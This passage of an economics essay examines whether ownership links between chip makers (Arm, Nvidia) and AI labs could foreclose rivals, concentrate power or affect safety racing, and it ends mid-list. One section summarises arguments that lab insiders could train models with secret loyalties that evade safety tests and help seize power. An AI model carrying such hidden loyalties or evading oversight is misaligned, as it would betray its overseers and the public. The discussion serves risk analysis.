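Suppose only one company makes a chip, which costs it $20 to produce. Several equally good labs use the chip, each spending another $10 on every unit of service, and the public will pay $100 a unit. Competition leaves the labs with no profit, so the chip maker can charge them $90 and earn $70 a chip. If it bought one lab and cut off the rest, it would sell the service for $100, bear the full cost of $30 and still earn $70. It would earn less by cutting off a lab that spends only $5 a unit on top of the chip, because it could have charged that lab up to $95.

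This argument assumes that the chip maker can collect the whole monopoly profit through its prices. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) showed that it may not be able to. In the double-markup example, the public buys 100 − p units at a price of p, and each chip costs 20 to make. The largest possible profit is 1,600, from selling 40 units at 60. The chip maker might try to earn it by selling 40 chips to one lab for 2,400, which is all the revenue the lab can expect.

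Once the lab has paid, however, the chip maker can sell 20 more chips to a second lab. The final price drops to 40. The second lab takes in 800, and the extra chips cost only 400 to make, so the chip maker can gain up to 400 more. The first lab, which paid 2,400, takes in only 1,600. A lab that foresees this will refuse to pay 2,400. If the chip maker negotiates with each lab in secret, it sells about 26.7 chips to each, the public pays about 46.7, and the chip maker earns about 1,422.

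If the chip maker buys the first lab, it no longer has a reason to undercut that lab. It sells 40 units through its own lab, supplies nothing to the other and earns the full 1,600, while the public pays 60 instead of 46.7. An exclusive contract could have the same effect. But Hart and Tirole point out that the first lab would find it hard to check what the chip maker shipped to others, and that courts have often been hostile to such contracts. The argument assumes that supply deals are secret, which is realistic because large chip orders are usually confidential.

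Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, found another way that refusing to sell can be profitable, this time with more than one supplier. When one supplier merges with a lab and stops selling to a competing lab, the competing lab has to buy from the remaining suppliers. Those suppliers face less competition and can charge more, so the competing lab's costs rise and it loses customers to the merged company.

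Hart and Tirole objected that the merged supplier would be tempted to go back on its refusal and sell at just under the price that the remaining suppliers now charged. That temptation is probably weaker in chips than in a business such as cement, because a chip company needs time to adapt its product to a customer's needs before it can start selling to that customer.

Hart and Tirole also studied markets where suppliers cannot make enough for everyone, the case closest to the recent market for AI chips. A supplier and a lab may then merge so that the supplier's limited output goes to that lab. A competing lab gets less and may give up. The other suppliers would then lose a customer and might stop investing in new capacity, which would worsen the shortage. To prevent this, another supplier may merge with the threatened lab, and Hart and Tirole call the result bandwagoning. Microsoft's investment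 in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic look a little like bandwagoning, though the labs' need for money explains them just as well.

Hart and Tirole say competition authorities should look hardest at mergers of companies that are large or efficient relative to their competitors and have done a lot of business with companies outside the merger. Nvidia meets both conditions. Arm certainly meets the second, since it licenses its technology to nearly every large chip designer and has sold very little directly to OpenAI.

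None of these models shows that harm is likely. *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) criticizes research since the 1980s for mostly proving that suppliers could harm competition in this way, with little discussion of when they would. Whether a particular owner would do so depends on what it would lose and gain by refusing a sale.

### When refusing a sale pays

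Consider an owner that controls a supplier and also has shares in a lab. The supplier turns away a purchase by a competing lab, which then loses one sale to the public. Five numbers decide whether the owner comes out ahead:

- a, the owner's share of the supplier
- s, the owner's share of its affiliated lab
- m, the supplier's margin on the sale it refuses
- d, the fraction of the competing lab's lost sales that the affiliated lab wins
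- M, the affiliated lab's margin on each sale it wins

The owner gains from refusing if

a × m < s × d × M

If m is 20, M is 100 and d is 0.4, a refusal costs the supplier 20 and brings the affiliated lab 40 on average. The owner's share of that loss and gain depends on how much of each company it owns.

| Owner's position | Owner's loss | Owner's gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns all of the supplier and all of the lab | 20 | 40 | Refuse |
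| Owns 86% of the supplier and 13% of the lab, as SoftBank does with Arm and OpenAI | 17.2 | 5.2 | Supply |
| Owns 86% of a supplier that sells its own competing chips | 17.2 | 34.4 | Refuse |
| Controls the supplier with 20% of its shares and owns all of the lab | 4 | 40 | Refuse |

With these numbers SoftBank has no reason to use Arm against OpenAI's rivals, because it would bear most of Arm's loss and receive little of OpenAI's gain. Much the same is true for Masayoshi Son personally, since his stake of roughly 30% in SoftBank reduces the loss and the gain in the same proportion. Nvidia's position is similar. It bears the whole loss on any chip it refuses to sell, and $30 billion at the price of the February round buys just under 4% of OpenAI, so it would give up 20 to gain about 1.6.

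The motive to refuse a licence is much stronger when Arm sells its own chips, because SoftBank then has the same 86% share in both the business that refuses the licence and the one that wins the customers. The licensees most at risk are those whose server processors compete with Arm's, whether or not they have anything to do with AI models. Determining how Arm has actually treated them requires evidence beyond this arithmetic.

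Google provides cloud computing to Anthropic, even though it owns both its chip business and its lab outright, and the table's first row suggests that such an owner should refuse to supply competitors. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would gain less from harming Anthropic, which could take its business to Amazon.

The test leaves out the extra chips that an affiliated lab will need if it wins customers. If the lab buys them from the same supplier, the supplier recovers part of its loss. In the example it gets back 0.4 × 20 = 8, which cuts SoftBank's loss from 17.2 to about 10.3, but SoftBank should still supply. The test also leaves out lawsuits and lasting damage to the supplier's reputation, and it assumes that the supplier's other shareholders cannot stop the refusal.

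A more important assumption is that the competing lab loses a sale each time Arm refuses a purchase. Arm's royalties are tiny compared with what a lab can earn from a server, which by itself would make refusal tempting. Suppose Arm makes $100 on each server and a lab makes $10,000. If every refusal left a competing lab one server short, SoftBank would lose $86 and gain $520. But the lab can buy servers with Intel or AMD processors instead. If it replaces nine of every ten, SoftBank's average gain falls to $52, less than the $86 it loses. SoftBank would profit from refusing only if the lab failed to replace more than about one server in six.

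Shortages can reverse the result too. A supplier with more orders than chips loses little by turning one buyer away, because it can sell the chip to someone else. If it earns 18 on the other sale instead of 20, it loses only 2. An investor with SoftBank's shares would then lose 1.7 and gain 5.2, and even Nvidia, with its small stake in OpenAI, would be close to breaking even. This holds only if the chip goes to the affiliated lab or to a customer outside that lab's market, since selling it to a third lab would leave the affiliated lab facing as much competition as before.

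### Control with a small stake

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because an owner with only 20% of the supplier has a stronger motive to refuse than one with all of it, as long as the 20% is enough to control the supplier's decisions. Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, worked out when this happens.

In their model, two companies buy from several suppliers and compete for the same customers. When one supplier cuts off one of these companies, the supplier loses L and the other company gains G. A fully merged supplier and customer would therefore refuse only if G is at least as large as L. But a company that controls the supplier through a share α bears only that share of the loss, so it refuses if

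G ≥ α × L

The supplier's other shareholders bear the rest of the loss and in effect subsidise the refusal. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the affiliated lab wins only a tenth of the competing lab's lost sales, so its gain (G) is 10 and the supplier's loss (L) is 20. A merged company would keep supplying because it would lose more than it gained. An owner with 20% of the supplier and all of the affiliated lab would refuse, because it would lose 4 and gain 10. A partial stake can therefore cause a refusal that a full merger would not.

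The buyer can gain control with well under half of the shares, because many shareholders do not vote. Levy and colleagues calculate from American voting records for 2015 that a 41.5% stake was enough for a majority of the votes cast at an average company, and 29.1% at companies worth less than $300 million. The danger is greatest at a supplier with thousands of small shareholders, because if a single large shareholder already controls the supplier, taking control costs more. The buyer then has to compensate that shareholder for the damage to their whole stake.

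The effect is the opposite when a supplier buys a share α of a customer, because the supplier still bears the whole loss from refusing that customer's rivals but gets only α × G in return. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is of this kind. SoftBank's position is similar because its share of the supplier is much larger than its share of the lab.

If SoftBank sold Arm shares to raise money but kept control of the company, each sale would reduce its share of any loss from harming Arm's customers, even though most people would see the sale as loosening SoftBank's grip. With the original numbers, SoftBank would gain more from favouring OpenAI than it would lose through Arm once its share of Arm fell below 26%. One way to keep control with a stake that small would be to hold a special class of shares with extra votes.

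Levy and colleagues' result depends on how well the law protects a supplier's other shareholders. If Arm's independent directors can stop a decision that hurts Arm, SoftBank can't impose the loss on Arm's other shareholders. Many countries, though not the United States, also require anyone who buys a controlling stake to offer to buy the remaining shares. Levy and colleagues show that, under this rule, the buyer would refuse to supply rivals only if it would also do so after a full merger.

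*Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* considers owners that can sometimes extract more than their share of a supplier's profit, for instance by making the supplier sell to them cheaply. Economists call this tunnelling. The more of the profit an owner already extracts, the more it loses when the supplier turns customers away. Partial ownership can make foreclosure more likely than a merger would, equally likely or less likely, depending on the rules for minority shareholders and internal prices.

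Evidence from older industries gives the theory some support. Levy and colleagues cite five studies in which cable television companies tended to favour their own channels and leave out others. Another study found that an oil refiner with its own petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where those stations faced more competition from independent ones.

A study of American railways offers evidence against this view. Shares in Chicago Northwestern, a smaller railway, rose on the news that Union Pacific was about to gain effective control of it with a partial stake. If investors had expected Union Pacific to turn away traffic from competing railways at Chicago Northwestern's expense, the shares should have fallen.

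### Ways to disadvantage a rival without refusing

Openly refusing to supply a rival invites a lawsuit. A supplier can hurt a rival more quietly by delivering late, giving the rival's engineers less help or holding back new features. Late delivery may cost the supplier the least, because a lab that gets a new generation of chips six months after its competitor still pays for them. The lab, however, may spend those months with a weaker model.

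*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models this kind of harm one step further along the chain, where a lab sells software companies access to its model and also has its own application. The lab can degrade its competitors' access without changing the price. Its incentive to do so is strongest when an application is built around one model's particular features, and weakens when software companies can switch providers cheaply.

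In January 2025, FTC staff published a study that looked for similar dangers in the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. By then the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the labs, and all three were developing their own models. In return for their money and discounted computing, they received shares, large commitments from the labs to spend on their clouds, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

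The staff warned that a cloud company might limit the computing available to its partner or to other labs. They quoted an employee of one cloud company who complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" and that steep discounts were encouraging hoarding. This is good evidence of unequal access to chips but weaker evidence about the effect of ownership, because a big customer may get a discount even if its supplier owns none of its shares.

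Information may be a more valuable advantage. The cloud companies could see their partners' models, development methods, revenue and confidential plans for designing chips together. One called this access a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. Another wrote that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining models sooner than if it waited for its own models to mature. A chip designer learns similar secrets when customers tell it years ahead what they plan to build. If nobody finds out, it loses nothing by passing them to an affiliated lab, so even a small stake could make this worthwhile.

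Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said the report showed that such partnerships can tie labs to one provider, keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information. Her staff more cautiously described what the partnerships could do and noted that the study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis.

An owner can also harm rival suppliers by having its affiliated lab buy only from the group. Hart and Tirole show that this can be profitable when there is more capacity than customers need, because a supplier that owns a buyer no longer has to compete for that buyer's orders. A rival that loses enough orders may close, and the surviving supplier can then raise prices for everyone.

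A chip designer can remove a competing supplier without owning a stake in an AI developer. In a letter described by Senator Warren's office (2026), US senators questioned Nvidia about a licensing deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some tasks, but the talks ended after Nvidia announced its deal, and OpenAI agreed to buy more chips from Nvidia. If the reports are right, Nvidia's deal with Groq caused OpenAI to lose an alternative supplier.

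### What a customer loses by being tied to one supplier

Even the customer inside a group may end up worse off if it has to use the group's products. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, compare this loss with the savings from joint ownership. In their analysis, a lab licenses its model to a company that adapts it and builds an application on it. After the first period, a competing lab offers another model, and the application company can switch. The more people use the application in the first period, the more the company learns about adapting the original model, and the cheaper that model becomes to keep using.

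If the lab and the application company merge, the licence fee between them disappears, so the merged company invests more in the application from the start. In this economic model, though, the merged company must keep using its own lab's AI model when a competing one might be cheaper to adapt.

In the example Xu and colleagues use to illustrate this trade-off, the merger doubles the application's quality in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.3 on their scale. If first-period experience with the original model does not reduce the cost of further adaptation, quality stays at 6.3 in the second period, whereas an independent company would have switched models and reached about 14.1. Users gain from the merger over the two periods only if that experience cuts the cost by roughly half or more.

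Xu and colleagues study AI models and applications, but a similar problem could arise between chips and labs. If SoftBank persuaded OpenAI to rely on an accelerator from Arm, OpenAI might save money at first but later miss out on a better chip from another company. The harm would be smaller if OpenAI could still buy some chips elsewhere. In an extension of their economic model, Xu and colleagues find that society is better off when the merged company can use the competing AI model for part of its work than when it can't use it at all.

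### Investors who own parts of several labs

Competition can also weaken when one investor owns shares in directly competing companies, an arrangement economists call common ownership. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and promised $50 billion to OpenAI. If OpenAI cuts its prices and takes customers from Anthropic, Amazon gains on one holding but loses on the other, so it may prefer that neither lab compete too hard.

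Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a general way to analyse such holdings, treating an investor's financial interest separately from its control. In one widely used version, a company's managers care about its owners' other investments in proportion to each owner's control. The weight that the managers of lab A give to lab B's profit is

weight = (sum of each investor's control of A × its share of B) / (sum of each investor's control of A × its share of A)

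Suppose an investor has 10% of both labs, and each shareholder's control of A equals its share. If A's founder owns the other 90% of A and nothing of B, the weight is (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1%, so A's managers would almost ignore B's profit. If 9,000 small shareholders own that 90% instead, with 0.01% each, the weight rises to about 99%. A's managers would then value B's profit nearly as much as their own, because the formula gives the 10% holder almost all the influence.

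That seems far too high, and it shows how much depends on the assumption about control. In the best-known test of the theory, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership by large investment funds had raised American air fares by roughly 3% to 7%. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), which discusses their work, says that economists can analyse these effects in theory but don't know very well how to measure control.

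O'Brien, one of the framework's inventors, has criticized how others have used it. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), he and Waehrer concluded that the research findings about minority shareholdings were not well enough established to guide policy. A year later, O'Brien wrote that the empirical work was not well grounded in economic theory and that nobody had settled how ownership turns into control.

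The evidence on airlines also concerns funds that hold small stakes in hundreds of companies and rarely negotiate special rights. Amazon sells computing to the labs it invests in and can bargain over the terms of each deal. This may give it more influence than a fund with the same number of shares. It also earns more when both labs grow and rent more computing, so it has a reason to want them to compete for customers.

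### Why owners might keep supplying rivals

Customers can often buy elsewhere. Arm has competitors in server processors, and labs can rent accelerators designed by Google, Amazon or AMD as well as Nvidia's. These alternatives are the best reason to doubt that owners could shut out rivals, but they protect customers more over several years than over a few months. The FTC's staff found that switching between specialised AI chips and cloud services could take a long time, partly because software written for one kind of chip may not run on another.

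Refusing to supply one customer can also drive away others. If Arm cut off one licensee, the rest would wonder whether they were next and might start designing processors for another instruction set. In the table's example of a supplier that sells its own chips, SoftBank gains a net 17.2 from each refusal. But it loses 17.2 on each purchase that other customers take elsewhere, so one such purchase per refusal would cancel the gain.

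An owner has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects the race to build superintelligence to end soon. Customers who feel threatened will keep buying its chips for a while, because new ones take so long to design. If the owner believed that the first company to build superintelligence would win an enormous prize, it might accept losing those customers later. Son talks about superintelligence in roughly these terms, but he also plans to lead SoftBank for another decade or more, so he would have to deal with the consequences.

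Lower prices could outweigh the harm in some cases. In the double-markup example, a full merger cut the final price far more than a 13% stake did, but it also gives the owner a much stronger motive to refuse rivals, which creates a serious risk of foreclosure. Control with a small stake need not be harmful either. Levy and colleagues cite a model in which companies use controlling stakes in a supplier to lower its prices, and the public benefits. For Arm and OpenAI, though, royalties are too small a cost for such savings to matter much.

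## The case that ownership could concentrate power over AI itself

Some critics of joint ownership worry more about power than about prices. They expect AI to take over much of the work that companies, armies and governments now pay people to do, so whoever controlled the AI would need far less cooperation from everyone else.

### Why AI could make its owners more powerful

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought set out an extreme version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse, resign or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines loyal only to one person. The people running a lab could train models with a secret loyalty that safety tests would miss, and the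 models would act on it once an army had installed them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Hadshar also described a quieter route. In this scenario, elections continue and everybody is getting richer, so voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most. Meanwhile, a small group of wealthy people decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what the public hears. She said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not restrain someone with a vast AI workforce.

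Workers have power partly because employers need them and governments tax what they earn. If AI does their work, there is a good chance that the income will go instead to the few companies that develop and own the technology, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026).

All this assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace most workers. But in *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI strengthens a few technology companies whether or not it works well. Employers and governments use it to make decisions about people who can't see how it works or contest the result. The three think newer labs have not much changed who holds power, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google back OpenAI and Anthropic. But they also call the companies' power inflated and open to disruption.

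There are good reasons to doubt that one owner could pull far ahead. An article in Lawfare argues that competitors quickly copy AI knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a social network, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. *How to Count AIs* points out that people will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI, and cites work by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly. These objections are stronger against a single dominant lab than against a small group of companies, because rivals can copy training methods in months but not data centres.

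*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a sensible test for such arguments. Anyone who predicts that concentration will lead to catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. If the influence is an investor's, they also have to explain how owning shares produces it. That explanation depends on whether the investor wants to direct the models, decide who may use them or turn the profits into political power.

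### Directing what the models do

A lab's staff shape a model when they choose its training data, reward some answers over others and write the instructions it receives before each conversation. Someone who controlled the staff could make the model favour a political party or hide damaging facts about its owner. This would matter more as more people came to rely on the model. In a hypothetical example from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, people delegate so many decisions to two companies' tools that the companies' owners gain influence over ordinary life.

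This power requires control rights, and in practice it belongs to the chief executive and whoever can replace them. Google's managers have it over Google DeepMind, which Google owns outright. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about 14% of Meta, but he has this power there because his special shares carry ten votes each and give him roughly 60% of the votes. SoftBank owns a similar fraction of OpenAI, but an ordinary 13% stake would not let it change the model's training instructions.

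A minority investor might bargain for more power than its shares carry. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, objects to a law in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, that gave large early investors special rights. But even a veto or a board seat gives an investor much less control than being able to instruct engineers.

An outside investor would find it even harder to arrange the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Somebody has to alter the training without colleagues noticing, so the investor would need accomplices inside the lab. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn mainly about executives and heads of government. Shareholders matter to their argument chiefly when they have enough votes to choose the executives, or too few to remove one who abuses the position.

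### Deciding who may use them

An owner could also choose who uses a model without changing the model itself. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance. A company can use its terms of service to decide what research its customers may do, or to suspend their accounts, with much the same effect as a public rule. He doesn't think a company violates anyone's rights just by being large. The danger is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the company makes its decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

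At present, a customer that one lab turns away can usually go to another or run a model that anyone can download. Exclusion would be more serious if the best models were much better than the rest and their developers kept them private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats a gap between labs' internal and public models as a real feature of the industry. An owner with early access to an internal model could use it to trade shares or design chips before competitors had anything comparable.

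Wide access to AI would not by itself rule out concentrated power either. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes a case in which a developer makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit.

An owner can exclude users only if it controls the lab's terms or something the users can't do without. Minority shareholders don't set those terms, but some are also suppliers. Amazon, for example, could in principle refuse cloud services to a company even if Amazon owned no shares in Anthropic. SoftBank likewise has a say over who may design processors for Arm's instruction set because it controls Arm, but its shares in OpenAI give it no comparable say over who may use ChatGPT.

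### Turning wealth into political influence

Political influence is the only kind of power that requires no votes in the lab, because even an investor with non-voting shares can raise money for it by selling some of them or borrowing against them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists ways companies can affect the state, including lobbying, donations, capturing regulators and owning infrastructure that governments depend on.

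According to Fortune (2026), AI investment added an estimated $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears what such concentrated wealth could do to society, and he and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. But founders usually choose who receives their money, so giving it away can reduce their fortunes without reducing their influence.

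*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted that a concentrated market would lead to more lobbying, because each company would have so much at stake. Later events fit this prediction. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were backing a network of political funds with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. This shows owners are willing to spend, but it doesn't show that the spending has changed any law.

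SoftBank is Japanese, and American law bars foreign companies from donating to candidates or spending money on election campaigns. SoftBank can still lobby, and a promise of investment may win it more access to officials than a donation would. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son announced Stargate at the White House beside the president.

A minority shareholder can therefore buy political influence but usually cannot direct the models or choose who uses them. The danger is greatest when one person or company can do all three. A founder who controls a lab could use its models to persuade voters, deny opponents access to them, and spend the profits on campaigns. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI does not let it do any of these things in the United States, though the stake has made SoftBank richer and it can spend money on lobbying.

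### Whether fewer labs would race less

However, safety researchers argue that a lab afraid of losing to a competitor may skip tests or release a model too soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind those that prioritise speed. If so, putting several labs under one owner could make everyone safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

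A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

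s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from carelessness and chooses a lower s.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

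| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, with µ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

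The finding about knowledge may not hold for real labs, which can watch one another and change course. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, two firms adjust their speed continually, and each can hold back as long as the other does. Hiding new capabilities makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds.

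More recent work mostly supports the idea that additional competitors raise the risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead to premature releases, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

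*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race among AI labs from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These are not forecasts. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which comes from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project.

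It is more useful to compare three labs that race with the same three labs under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to making models more capable. The rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Gan chose the rule that gives the three labs the highest combined payoff, which is also what an investor who owned and controlled all of them would want. This is probably the best safety argument for concentrated ownership.

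An investor who controls only one lab can do little to reduce the risk. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common pace and the other two respond in their own interest, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. In his model, labs would slow just as much without a single owner if they published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. But he notes that real releases come late and also reach foreign rivals.

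### Why a single owner could still be dangerous

With only one team, Armstrong and colleagues' model would produce no disasters, because they assume that the team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly and that only a rival would give it a reason to hurry. But a real monopolist would want its profits sooner, and some risks may remain however long it waits.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a monopolist, which keeps developing its technology until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk of losing everything. Two competing firms go at least as far and often further, so competition adds to the danger that a monopolist would already accept. The monopolist weighs only its own losses, and Gan's common rule likewise leaves out harm to anyone but the labs. A planner who also counted the public's losses would slow down further.

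Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out what the winner does with a working AI. It counts only accidents as disasters, but its enmity term, e, shows why a success might be bad for other people. An outsider in the position of a losing team receives 1 − e when someone else succeeds. If e is 1, the outsider receives 0 from a single owner whose AI works perfectly, the same as from a certain disaster. Merging the teams removes the risk that they will cut corners, but it leaves everyone else dependent on the intentions of whoever runs the merged team.

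Partial ownership would not even reduce the number of teams. SoftBank's purchase of 13% of OpenAI, for example, left as many labs in the race as before. An investor with shares in several labs might reduce the enmity between them if it had enough influence to make their managers care about one another's success. In the model, with µ = 2 and five teams that know nobody's capability, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Competition economists worry that this loss of rivalry could raise prices, but it may also improve safety. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the obvious candidate to reduce their enmity, but it has little reason to slow them down while both pay it for computing.

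The gap between labs may matter as much as how many labs there are. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Two labs could therefore be more dangerous than five evenly matched ones if one of the two is desperate to catch up.

### Supervising a few companies

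A government can inspect three labs more thoroughly than thirty. It needs fewer experts and can more easily notice when one lab behaves differently from the others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, needed only six companies to agree. They promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, though, with no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan's model suggests that it won't slow the race.

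Concentrated computing power also makes AI easier for governments to regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained that anyone can copy a program, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, so a government can count them, find out who has them and block their sale. The United States already restricts exports of Nvidia's chips to China. Because five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, a rule that bound only them would cover most of it.

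Restricting that computing power would not always reduce risk. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda told UChicago News that when there are few firms, extra resources may make them safer, because they can do more safety work while also developing faster. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That could work in their model, but it would also give a few owners a protected market and a strong reason to lobby to keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government action to slow AI could mainly protect established companies.

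A regulator of a few very large companies is especially easy to capture. It may rely on them for technical advice, hire from them and run its own systems on their clouds. A small group of companies can also agree more easily on what to ask for. The government is a danger too, because an official who can cut off a dangerous lab's chips can also cut off a political opponent's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state for much the same reason. Splitting the authority among several agencies and courts would make such abuse harder, but it would also make decisions somewhat slower.

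Supervision of the labs doesn't necessarily extend to their owners. SoftBank, Microsoft and Amazon hold shares in labs that signed the accord, but none of them signed it. If one of them pressed a lab to weaken its safety controls, the main obstacle would be the lab's own board, including the independent committee the accord calls for.

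## Has Arm's move into selling chips harmed its licensees?

Arm is the best available test of whether the owner of a chip designer will use it against competitors. Arm now sells its own processors while licensing its technology to companies that make rival ones. Qualcomm, a licensee that designs processors for phones, laptops and increasingly data centres, has been in court with Arm since 2022. In October 2026 a jury found that Arm had broken its contract with Qualcomm and interfered in Qualcomm's dealings with Meta. The jury rejected four of Qualcomm's six claims and awarded it $2.

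### What licensees need from Arm

How much Arm could hurt a customer depends on what the customer licenses.

| Type of licence | Who designs the cores | Examples | What the customer still needs from Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made cores | Arm | Google's Axion, Amazon's Graviton | Each new generation of cores |
| Compute subsystem (several Arm designs already joined together) | Arm | Microsoft's Cobalt | Each new generation of the subsystem |
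| Architecture licence | The customer | Qualcomm's Oryon, Apple's processors | New versions of the instruction set, plus tests and fixes |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have to go back to Arm every few years for new designs, while Qualcomm can keep improving its own cores under its existing contract. The cloud companies, which matter most to AI, would therefore be more exposed if Arm turned hostile than Qualcomm, which has complained the loudest.

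Arm's customers often compete with one another, as Apple and Samsung do in phones and Amazon and Google do in cloud computing. Customers tell Arm years ahead what they plan to build, and Arm's engineers help them test and debug their designs. This was fairly safe while Arm sold no chips, because it collected a royalty whichever customer won. People in the industry often compared Arm to Switzerland for its neutrality.

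Higher royalties alone are poor evidence that Arm wants to shut anyone out, because it had good reason to raise prices long before it had a chip to sell. In January 2025 Reuters described court exhibits about an Arm plan called Picasso, which dated from at least 2019 and aimed to add about $1 billion to its yearly smartphone revenue over a decade. Arm's executives had discussed raising some royalties by as much as 300%. Haas writes that the current version of the instruction set, Armv9, already earns much higher royalty rates than the one before.

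### How Nvidia's bid for Arm failed

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank, a deal that would have ended that neutrality. SoftBank would have taken more than half of the price in Nvidia shares, giving it roughly 7% or 8% of Nvidia. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's technology to everyone. Qualcomm opposed the takeover, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech*, and Google and Microsoft reportedly objected too.

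In December 2021 the FTC's four commissioners voted unanimously to sue. Their complaint covered three products in which Nvidia used Arm's technology and competed with other licensees:

- processors for advanced driver-assistance systems in cars
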